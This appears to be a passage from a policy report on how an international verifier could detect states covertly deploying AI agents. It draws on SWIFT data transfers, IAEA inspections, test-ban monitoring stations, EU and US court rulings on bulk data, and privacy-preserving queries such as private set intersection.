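SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment messages between banks worldwide. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained large amounts of its data by subpoena. Newspapers exposed the program in 2006, and European data protection authorities found that SWIFT had broken EU law. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected an interim agreement on the transfers by 378 votes to 196. Parliament then approved a revised agreement, which took effect that August.

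The US Treasury sends its request to SWIFT. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks that the request is as narrow as possible, and SWIFT then sends the data in bulk. Treasury analysts may search the data for a person only if they already have reason to believe that the person has a link to terrorism, and independent overseers, including one appointed by the EU, can block a search. Within five years, the Treasury has to delete any data it hasn't extracted.

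The agreement also prohibits "data mining or any other type of algorithmic or automated profiling". A verifier under the same terms could look up a suspected front company and see whom it had paid abroad, but couldn't search for payment patterns typical of agents.

In 2011 Europol's data protection supervisors complained that the requests were too abstract to check properly. In 2013, after reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had tapped SWIFT directly, the European Parliament called for the agreement's suspension. The European Commission found no evidence of a breach and kept the agreement in place. A state asked to share payment data with an AI verifier would also have good reason to worry that the other side might be collecting data secretly, which would make an agreed channel less reassuring.

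### What nuclear inspectors learn from others

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Until 1991 it concentrated on sites that states had declared, and it missed Iraq's secret program. Its board then affirmed that inspectors could use all available information, including satellite images, open sources and intelligence supplied by member states.

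North Korea was an early test. The agency's samples didn't match North Korea's account of its plutonium, and American satellite photographs showed what looked like hidden waste sites. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and the next month announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

This combination of the agency's own measurements and a member state's images would be the natural model for external footprints. A website's logs or a bank's alert would justify a question or an inspection, which would then have to produce the proof. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, and warn that an international agency with its own spies would expose states to new risks.

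A state suspected of covertly deploying AI agents can claim that platform, payment or network records are forged. Iran said this about documents on nuclear weapons research that the United States and others gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA judged them credible overall in 2011, after checking them against information from more than ten countries and from its own work. Russia later objected more generally to the use of intelligence in IAEA assessments, fearing that rivals would manipulate them. Digital logs may be easier to forge than a plutonium sample, so a verifier would need matching records from at least two holders with no common interest.

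### The test ban's shared sensors

The organization preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories that detect earthquakes, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles. It sends the data to every signatory state that wants them. It leaves each state to decide from the same measurements whether a test has taken place, which makes it difficult to accuse the organization of taking sides.

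But the host countries operate the stations. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile range, several Russian stations that monitor radioactivity stopped sending data. Russia replied that sending the data was voluntary because the treaty isn't in force.

A verifier with no power over private companies could still run its own instrumented test sites in many countries. It could make them look like ordinary shops, forums and code documentation, and share the raw logs with all parties. The sites would record only agents that happened to visit, and false alarms would still be a problem. But a suspected state couldn't switch off sites hosted elsewhere, and other states could check the evidence for themselves.

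### Searches across everyone's data

Several courts have ruled on whether a government may search the records of people it has no reason to suspect. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the EU's data retention law in 2014, and in 2016 it rejected national laws that made carriers keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed automated analysis of all users' traffic data only while a country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The criteria used in the analysis must be reliable, and a person must review each match before the authorities act on it.

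Agent detection would have trouble meeting those conditions. If covert agents are as rare as they are on the hypothetical platform, nearly all the matches would be innocent accounts, and someone would have to review each of them.

Intelligence services have more freedom to collect such data. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but found that the British system lacked safeguards such as independent authorization. A government could therefore search bulk traffic for a rival's agents under its own intelligence law and pass a tip to the verifier. The verifier would then have to prove that the tip is genuine, a problem the IAEA also faces.

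In the United States, the NSA collected records of most domestic phone calls until 2015, arguing that all of them were relevant to terrorism investigations. A federal appeals court rejected this reading of the law in May 2015. The USA FREEDOM Act, passed the next month, required the government to request records using a specific term, such as a phone number, and left the records with the phone companies.

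### Trade secrets and refusals

A platform could object that its logs reveal how it catches spammers, and an AI developer could object that its logs reveal its research. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company can ask for changes to a data request on such grounds. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says commercial considerations shouldn't lead to automatic refusal, but may change how researchers get access, for instance by adding security requirements.

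Fines and deadlines lose most of their effect when the suspect is a state. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification needs at least some participation from the monitored countries. An agreement could penalize countries that refuse. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a procedural breach, or presuming that the country has committed a substantive violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

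External footprints can be recorded outside the suspected state, which then can't withhold them. If a Chinese laboratory's agents shop on an American website, for example, the logs are in the United States. The same is true in reverse. But the suspected state can withhold the records that link those logs to an operator, such as which company used an IP address in Shanghai.

### Queries that leave the data in place

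Several designs let a verifier query records without collecting them. The oldest working example is Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, under which banks search their own records and the requester learns only where there is a match.

Suppose a verifier suspects a data center that uses 12 network addresses. The verifier sends the addresses to 20 platforms with 10 million accounts each and asks how many accounts have logged in from them. Seventeen platforms find none, and the other three find 53 in total. The verifier then seeks legal orders for data on those 53 accounts and receives no individual records on the remaining 200 million or so.

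A query to a platform reveals whom the verifier suspects, and a platform employee might warn the operator. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, can prevent this. Each side scrambles its list so that the two can find the entries they have in common without revealing the rest. The method works for exact identifiers such as addresses, card numbers and wallets, but is much less suited to fuzzy descriptions like "types too evenly".

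For questions about behavior, the DSA's secure processing environments are a better fit. Researchers run their analysis on a machine that the platform or a third party operates, and the underlying data never leaves it. Baker and colleagues propose limiting what an auditor may take out of such an environment, perhaps to a yes or no about compliance, or a fixed amount of extra detail. They also suggest using AI auditors, whose memory the parties could wipe afterwards.

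A search can return a large number of records even when the data stays with the companies that hold it. Under the USA FREEDOM Act, phone companies also returned the records of people in contact with a target, and of those people's contacts. In 2018 the NSA received more than 434 million call records, including duplicates, from orders on an estimated 11 targets. That year it deleted records going back to 2015 because companies had sent some that it had no right to receive, and it later shut the program down.

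The verifier also has to trust the data holder's answer. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée* quotes a Commission representative who acknowledges this problem with platform data and recommends checking the data against other sources. A verifier could also test the platform with decoys. If it secretly ran 20 accounts from the listed addresses and the platform reported all 20, it could be 95% confident that the platform was missing less than about 14% of such accounts. This assumes the platform can't tell the decoys from the other accounts, which is doubtful if the platform is helping the suspect.
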